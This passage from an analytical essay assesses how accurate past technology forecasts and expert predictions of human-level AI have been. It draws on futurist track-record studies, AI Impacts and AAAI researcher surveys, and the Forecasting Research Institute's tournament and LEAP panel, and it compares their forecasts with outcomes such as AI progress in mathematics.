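The ten graders in that study were senior US Army scientists, and each statement received at least four assessments. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving more weight to those who knew the field best. They left out statements too vague to judge. They also did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, so a list of forecasts could score 76% even if it missed the most important invention.

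Fye and colleagues' study has a selection problem too. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project behind the study first verified 310 forecasts, and a later extension verified 1,055 of the 2,279 that analysts found in 300 documents. The rest, more than half, were too vague or went unverified, and they could well have been more or less accurate than the verified ones.

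Arb Research tried to avoid picking famous successes. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work and chose the three writers because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Counting ambiguous cases as failures would lower Asimov's success rate from 44% to 35%.

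Arb also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time, from generally known to prescient. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, compared with 10 of 21 for Asimov and 14 of 24 for Clarke. The ratings help separate foresight from stating the obvious, but the raters had to guess what people in the 1950s and 1960s would have found obvious. Karnofsky concludes that the writers did reasonably well for people making casual guesses, and that modern forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust because more work goes into them. He admits there is no clear benchmark. He was also arguing that people should take such forecasts seriously, so he had a stake in the answer.

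A success rate is weak evidence of calibration unless the forecaster also said how likely each event was. Kahn and Wiener came close to doing this when they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that their innovations were very likely to arrive. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks this means that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true. He bases this on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they suggested even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. They should therefore have given anything on the main list a probability above 83%.

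If Kahn and Wiener had given each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, and 45 had arrived, their Brier score would have been 0.45. Giving each one 50% would have earned a better score of 0.25. Muehlhauser notes that when untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to moderately hard general-knowledge questions, they are usually right 70–80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener did considerably worse. But their wording leaves some doubt, and elsewhere in the book they say they are not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

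This is a better reason to distrust very high confidence about AGI than to distrust any particular date. We can't use the 45% as the probability that a confident AGI forecast will come true, because the list includes everything from business computers to human hibernation. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, so we don't know whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their colleagues.

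### Forecasts about computing

Forecasts about computers have done better than most. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication succeeded, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for technologies that collect or process information, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, although their data did not show why.

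Albright attributes the successful computer forecasts to the falling cost and rising power of computers, trends that were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades. This supports people who forecast AI by extending measured trends in computing power and performance. However, the successful forecasts were mostly about uses of computers, such as their spread through business, which needed no new theory of intelligence. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the record for computers is less relevant.

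Luu's criticism of Kurzweil shows how a trend can mislead even in computing. Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow faster and faster, partly because he fitted a curve to data that included a much older kind of hardware. According to Luu, semiconductor engineers at the time already knew that the recent burst of growth couldn't last. A forecaster who extends the curves for AI models should ask what inputs produce them and whether the companies can keep supplying those inputs.

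### Experts and trend extrapolation

Fye and colleagues compared nine features of forecasts, including the technology, its maturity and the type of publication. Only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were the most accurate. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but the experts were worse at predicting when. Events were about as likely to come earlier than predicted as later.

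If this carries over to AI, experts deserve more trust when they say that AGI is possible than when they give a year. But the finding doesn't show that AGI will happen if experts expect it. Fye and colleagues observed which methods people had used rather than testing each method on the same questions, so experts may have predicted events that were easier or already under way.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) checked two kinds of forecasts of energy technology costs against the costs observed in 2019. The first kind came from earlier expert elicitations, in which specialists gave a range of values with probabilities attached, e.g. a cost that they thought solar power had a 5% chance of exceeding. The second kind came from statistical models that used only past data. One type of model assumes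 that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and another that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the actual costs fell outside the experts' ranges more often. But both the experts and the models generally underestimated progress. The study also covers energy costs in only one year. The same policies and market changes affected several of the technologies, so its results are correlated in the same way that AI questions are.

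Unlike energy costs, which have a unit and a long series of past values, AGI has no agreed unit. Some of its ingredients do, such as computing power and scores on particular tests, so the study supports using trends to forecast those. Someone still has to judge what score or amount of computing power would count as AGI, because the energy models can't be used to decide that.

### Expertise, fame and style of thinking

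Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions of a technology's effects on society were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. The predictions he studied are at least 85 years old and rarely included probabilities, but his findings fit what the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found in politics.

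For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked for probabilities in advance, which most of the technology reviews did not do. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third probability, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them.

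The way people thought mattered more than their years of experience or academic qualifications, which made little difference. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling people who explained most events with one big theory "hedgehogs" and people who combined many smaller ideas and readily changed their minds "foxes". Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory.

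Tetlock also found that the experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. A confident person with one simple story makes a better guest than someone who often qualifies their claims. This doesn't show that fame makes people wrong, and Tetlock measured demand for political commentary, whereas Hinton and LeCun are famous mainly for their research. The finding is still a good reason not to choose AI experts by how often newspapers quote them.

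Luu reviewed futurists' predictions and reached a similar conclusion about thinking styles. The least accurate futurists applied one or two ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject, while the most accurate people knew their subject in detail and examined their past mistakes. However, Luu picked the accurate people partly from memory, after the futurists on Wikipedia's list had all done badly, so this comparison is much weaker than Tetlock's.

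In the scaling dispute, a hedgehog could be someone who thinks that more computing power will overcome every obstacle, or that a system trained to predict text can never reason, whatever it does. Asking experts what result would change their minds may help identify both kinds. But Tetlock's evidence comes from politics, and one of the big theories about AI may be correct.

### Dated predictions of human-level AI

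Armstrong and Sotala analysed the nearest thing to a track record on AGI itself, a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 give a date for human-level AI, and about a third of those put it 16 to 25 years away. By 2012, 15 predictions had failed, and these had put human-level AI about as many years away as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

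This inference is unreliable because the record so far is bound to make optimists look worse than sceptics. Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed has failed, and no prediction can have succeeded. Someone who predicted 2100 can't have failed yet, however poor their reasoning. The record does show that some early optimists were wrong by decades. In AI Impacts' version of the data, all six predictions made before 1980 expected human-level AI within about 30 years.

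Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts isn't useful here because it depended on the spreadsheet error that Grace found. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted her correction.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added some missing predictions and ended up with 65 predictions. It then sorted the people who made them by occupation. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median, among predictions made since 2000, of 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The groups are small, with 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. The figures show which groups were more optimistic, but they don't measure accuracy because none of these dates has arrived.

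Part of the difference may again be that optimists chose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that choosing people from an optimistic field moves the median about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary public statements moves it by less than one decade. Correcting for the first effect alone would move the AGI researchers' median from 2033 to about 2053, close to that of the other AI researchers. But if the AGI researchers chose their field because they had good evidence that AGI was near, this correction would remove some of their knowledge along with their bias.

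## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys include researchers who never give interviews or make public predictions, but most of these surveys are old for a field that changes so fast. In the newest and smallest study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common these views are among AI researchers.

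The two most quoted surveys are older. The AAAI published its survey in March 2025, and the latest full results from AI Impacts date from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had also run a 2024 edition, with results "coming soon". The published AI Impacts forecast dates are therefore best read as a record of what researchers expected in 2023.

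### What the AAAI asked

Francesca Rossi, then the AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write a report on 17 topics, and the society's staff surveyed the wider community on the same topics. According to the AAAI report, 475 people responded. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so the answers are at least 20 months old. The report's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

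Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. The 76% who doubted scaling may therefore come from a group much smaller than 475. Even if only 150 people answered, the margin of sampling error would be about seven percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the majority. Self-selection could matter more than sampling error. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, tells readers to keep this bias in mind when reading the results on that topic.

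In the report's wording, these respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. This phrase includes no date and isn't limited to language models.

Many news reports changed the claim. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to the scaling of large language models and to all 475 respondents. The Decoder's headline also mentioned language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that hundreds of researchers said the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way.

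Narrowing the claim to language models is mostly sound, because anyone who doubts that all current approaches together are enough should also doubt that one of them is. The phrases "dead end" and "the wrong way" are more misleading, because the 76% could include respondents who think language models will be a large part of the first AGI but need one further invention.

"Unlikely" is also a vague word. In one of its questions, AI Impacts defined "unlikely" as a probability of 10–40% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. If the AAAI's respondents used the words similarly, someone who saw a 35% chance that scaling alone would produce AGI would count as a sceptic.

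Some of them seem to have thought that symbolic methods were missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logical statements, whereas a language model works with learned parameters. However, 79% of those who answered these questions said reasoning was relevant to their own research. Some of them probably work on symbolic methods, which gives them the kind of professional interest in the answer that Goldman warns about.

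### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

The AI Impacts surveys have asked researchers almost the same questions about when human-level AI will arrive since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). Respondents received $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The journal version of the paper appeared in October 2025, so some people cite these answers as if they were two years newer.

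Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for an event, e.g. a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged all the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call this year the median, but it isn't the middle respondent's date.

Suppose one person gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2035, while another gives it 10% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. The average of their 50% dates is 2065. But if their probability curves are averaged instead, the combined forecast reaches 50% between 2035, when it is a little below 50%, and 2050, when it is about 55%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

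Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), covered all tasks. The other, which they put to different random subsets of respondents, covered the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance by | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by |
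|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six venues rather than the two covered in 2022, but this doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from those two gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest. Researchers had apparently been surprised by the same events as everyone else. Their forecasts for particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

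AI Impacts came closest to the scaling question when it asked what had driven past progress. The preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports that respondents were asked to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs. They thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that less work by researchers or slower improvement in algorithms would have reduced it least, but that all five inputs had mattered substantially. So many people answered 0% or 100% that the researchers suspected some had misunderstood the question. Someone who credits cheaper computing with the last decade's progress can also still doubt that it will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

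### Framing effects

The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all labour, respondents had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.

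A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the years for fixed probabilities, and the other half estimated the probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040, while the second group's gave the same chance within 34 years, or by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

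As a third approach, the researchers asked people how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered during their time in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far below the 93 years for all labour. However, an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before AI can do everything.

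The choice of question can change the forecast date more than the choice of expert group. 80,000 Hours compared five groups, whose dates for a 25% chance spanned 21 years, while two questions put to the same population of researchers produced 50% dates 69 years apart. A comparison between researchers' views and those of company heads therefore needs to state which question the researchers answered. The change between survey editions is more reliable than the date itself, because each edition mixed the two wordings in the same way.

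### Eminence, seniority and region

If better researchers foresaw the future of AI more clearly, one might expect the most eminent to give different dates from the rest. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, allow a rough comparison, although they collected the answers in 2012 and 2013 and only posted the paper in this form in 2025. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists the people they approached:

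- the 100 most-cited authors in AI
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI

Müller and Bostrom used the weaker definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers most human professions rather than every task. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI, the same as the Greek association's members, while people from the AGI conferences gave 2040. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied. In this small sample, forecasts differed more by interest in AGI than by citations, as they did in the public predictions that Armstrong and AI Impacts sorted by occupation.

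Grace and colleagues checked the same thing in 2023 by dividing respondents into quarters by number of citations and by years in the field. Neither had a significant effect on when people expected HLMI. But each quarter contained only 36 to 65 people, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several years. It also provides little evidence about the few researchers at the very top, since a Turing Award laureate and a moderately successful professor might both fall into the highest quarter.

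Where respondents studied mattered more. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and all three editions found earlier dates for Asia than for North America. Nobody has shown which region's researchers forecast better, but the difference means that a survey's result depends on how many people from each region reply.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, including some who had answered in 2016. Surveying the same people again can show whether individuals changed their minds or only the sample changed, an advantage shared by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. When Grace and colleagues compared their own later editions with 2016, however, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. According to AI Impacts'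 *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so the two results may not conflict. Because wording strongly affects these forecasts, Zhang and colleagues' HLMI dates don't belong in the same series as Grace and colleagues'.

### How the milestone forecasts have turned out

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hasn't arrived, but AI can now do some of the narrower tasks in the surveys, so researchers' forecasts for those tasks can be compared with events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues, gives the forecast dates from the first edition of the survey.

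| Task | Edition | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Late: no robot could do it by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Early: language models could by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Open, but the 2023 respondents expected it in about 2035 |
| Build a website that handles payments | 2023 | 2028 at the latest | Early: coding agents could by 2026 |
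| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Open |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2022 and 2023 | mid-2040s | Partly arrived in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Early: 2026 |

The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The survey task also required AI to work without further human input. The mathematics OpenAI released in October fits this condition well, since *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single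 prompt each. The theorem task has been only partly achieved, because it requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and people supplied the problems in this batch.

An event's early arrival doesn't by itself make a 50% date wrong. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a median of 27 years would have meant a probability of about 7% within the first three. However, a forecaster who gave success in those three years a 7% probability would get a Brier score of about 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

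The direction of the errors is more informative than any single error. Researchers predicted dates that were too late for tasks that consist of writing, programming or mathematics, and too early for folding laundry. In the 2022 survey, the predicted dates for most of the tasks repeated from 2016 had moved later. That survey closed in early August, about four months before ChatGPT appeared.

Grace and colleagues called a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Feasibility can therefore come up to a year before anyone demonstrates the task, so the early arrivals were even earlier than the table suggests. However, Grace and colleagues kept asking about old tasks even if AI could already do them. The fitted curves cover only the future, so the combined date for those tasks was bound to be too late. A fair comparison would leave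 them out rather than count them as failed predictions.

The early arrivals also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one success for the optimists than to several. They also don't show that HLMI will come well before 2047. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including wiring houses, so its date depends on the last task they master. For AGI defined by office work alone, the record is better evidence that the researchers' dates were too late.

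### Who answers, and how much thought they give it

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, so the respondents might differ from the rest. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. The survey therefore underrepresented company researchers and senior scientists, two of the groups whose knowledge a forecaster might most want.

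Known differences in response rates seem too small to change the result much. People who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and reported a region, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise this to about 46%. Since they expected HLMI 11 years earlier, the overall date would move by less than a year. Such a correction can't account for unmeasured differences, such as whether people who find the question silly ignored the invitation. The 2024 edition let non-respondents explain why they didn't take part, but only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

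AI Impacts tried to keep strong opinions from affecting who took part. It described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and sent several reminders. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, which had a response rate of 4%. Sarma and colleagues still suspect that expert surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. A vague invitation can't remove that bias entirely, because everyone invited had already chosen a career in AI.

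A more serious weakness is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. In 16 minutes, they had to give probabilities for several events as well as opinions on AI's risks. Grace and colleagues had to discard some answers from 206 people, about one in thirteen, who gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. Such answers are impossible, which suggests haste or unfamiliarity with probabilities. The researchers describe the respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill.

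But the 7.6% also counts in the survey's favour, because it means that enthusiasts and people worried about AI were at most a small part of the sample. They probably make up most of the people who volunteer predictions in public. People with no strong commitment to an answer mostly haven't studied the question, and surveying only those who have would bring back the self-selection that a broad survey is meant to reduce.

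Averaging thousands of careless answers can still produce a good estimate if the mistakes are independent, because guesses that are too early cancel guesses that are too late. Averaging can't remove a mistake that most people share. Respondents who were asked how likely a milestone was by fixed years gave different dates from those who were asked when it would reach fixed probabilities, so at least one group was off by many years on average. The late dates for mathematics may be another shared mistake. A larger sample would have measured these errors more precisely but wouldn't have reduced them.

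## Forecasting contests and expert panels

The 2023 AI Impacts survey took little of each researcher's time and paid the same whatever they predicted. Forecasting contests and standing panels give people more time, set the criteria for each question in advance and often pay for accuracy. They also ask AI experts and superforecasters the same questions, so the two groups can be compared directly. Most of the answers known so far concern events within three years of the forecast, so they are better evidence of who understands the pace of AI progress than of who can predict when AGI will arrive.

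### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy about the near future correlates with any particular view of the distant future. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

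Four of the results concern AI. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
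|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, their Brier scores are close (0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts) because the Brier score penalises all confident errors almost equally. Comparing the probabilities directly is more informative, and the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in AI models contributed to all four outcomes. If the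 questions amount to a single one, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

The climate questions are a reason for caution about even that. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their lead on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI in those years.

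Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a much larger gain than could have come from choosing the best group.

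Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and "continue the current trend". The median forecast may have beaten "no change" but didn't beat "continue the current trend". The rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, though "no change" would have done badly on the AI benchmarks. The result supports the older finding that a forecaster should start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

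The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. But participants' accuracy in predicting the next three years had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various catastrophic risks by 2100. The four results above are too few and too closely related to rank individuals by their accuracy on AI questions alone.

A more relevant test is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he affirms it, both groups will score poorly, but the experts will score much better than the superforecasters. If he doesn't, their scores will barely differ.

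### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel chose its members

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has questioned the same people repeatedly since June 2025. For its experts, the institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it drew up lists from four communities:

- computer scientists with the most citations in AI or with top-rated papers at leading conferences
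- prominent economists, including specialists in the economics of AI
- employees of well-funded AI companies and contributors to leading models
- research staff at institutions that work on AI policy

It also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts completed at least one set of forecasts: 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. A typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and a typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The institute ties part of their rewards to accuracy, using scoring rules that favour honest answers.

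LEAP still selects its members by reputation, although fame was no sign of accuracy among the political experts studied by Philip Tetlock, one of LEAP's designers. Unlike a list of famous names, though, LEAP has its members make numerical forecasts that someone can later check.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Many of its members work on dangers from AI. Employees of the leading AI developers made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. When the institute gave more weight to under-represented groups, its results hardly changed. But weighting can't recover the views of people who didn't respond. If the developers' best-informed employees were too busy or too bound by secrecy to answer, the panel has lost some of the inside knowledge that makes company staff worth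 asking.

Academics, industry employees and policy experts gave similar forecasts. The institute compared pairs of expert categories 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts differed a great deal, and their disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Since the categories hardly differ, nearly all the disagreement must be between experts in the same category. A forecaster therefore gains little by choosing to trust academics or industry employees as a group, and would learn more by finding out which individuals are accurate.

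This also complicates the idea that optimists choose to work for AI companies. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical than company researchers, but most of the people they interviewed were far closer to the leading models than the average LEAP member. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel shows that working in the AI industry isn't by itself associated with forecasting early dates, but not whether working in the most advanced laboratories is.

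The institute summarises the predictions of those companies' heads as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The LEAP experts expected slower progress on nearly everything, from AI's scientific achievements to its effect on employment. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because company heads seldom say which jobs an AI would have to master to count as AGI. But the panel's industry employees agree with its professors, so a company head who predicts AGI by 2028 isn't expressing the usual view of the industry.

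### What the panel's AGI forecast implies

In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the conditional probability rises evenly from 50% in 2050 to the experts' 75% in 2065, it passes 62.5% in about 2057, so the panel's unconditional median is about seven years later than its conditional median.

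Multiplying medians is only approximate, as a panel of three invented experts shows:

| Expert (invented) | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

The medians in the first two columns are the same as LEAP's, but the median overall chance is 24% rather than 40%. The real discrepancy is probably smaller, because experts who think AGI is likely this century presumably also tend to expect it sooner, and multiplying the medians gives a good estimate when the two answers rise together. The institute could check this by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

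Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their conditional median was three years earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament they had been much more doubtful about AI than the specialists, but they seem to have changed their minds more since then. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. We can't tell from the shift whether the new ratings are better, but Tetlock found that readiness to revise is one of the habits of accurate forecasters.

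### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 LEAP experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Their median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the survey closed.

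The official answer will be yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, credibly reports that AI has solved one, or that people have solved one with substantial help from AI. If it does so before the end of 2027, the median expert will get a Brier score of 0.81 on the 2027 forecast and 0.16 on the 2040 forecast. The experts were right that AI would probably solve or help solve one of the problems eventually, but badly wrong about how soon.

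Some of the low probabilities reflected the prize's procedure rather than doubts about AI. Several panellists pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. The question required only a report that someone had found a solution, not an award, so these panellists may have been answering a stricter question than the one they were asked.

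The panellists' other reasons resembled the arguments over scaling. Most panellists with high forecasts thought incremental improvements to current language models would be enough, especially if combined with human mathematicians and proof-checking software. Those with low forecasts often replied that current models combine known techniques but can't produce the new concepts such a problem needs, and some called for "entirely new architectures". The two groups also trusted different authorities. Optimists cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that a solution to one of the problems might be a year or a year and a half away. One sceptic cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious.

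The company head was much closer to the truth, although a rival company reached the milestone first, slightly later than he had suggested. In this case, inside knowledge outweighed a financial interest. But this is only one case, involving problems whose solutions a computer can check, and someone who was right about mathematics could still be wrong about office work.

Two other LEAP forecasts proved too low almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The size of the surprise is uncertain because the section contained only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on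 the article. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

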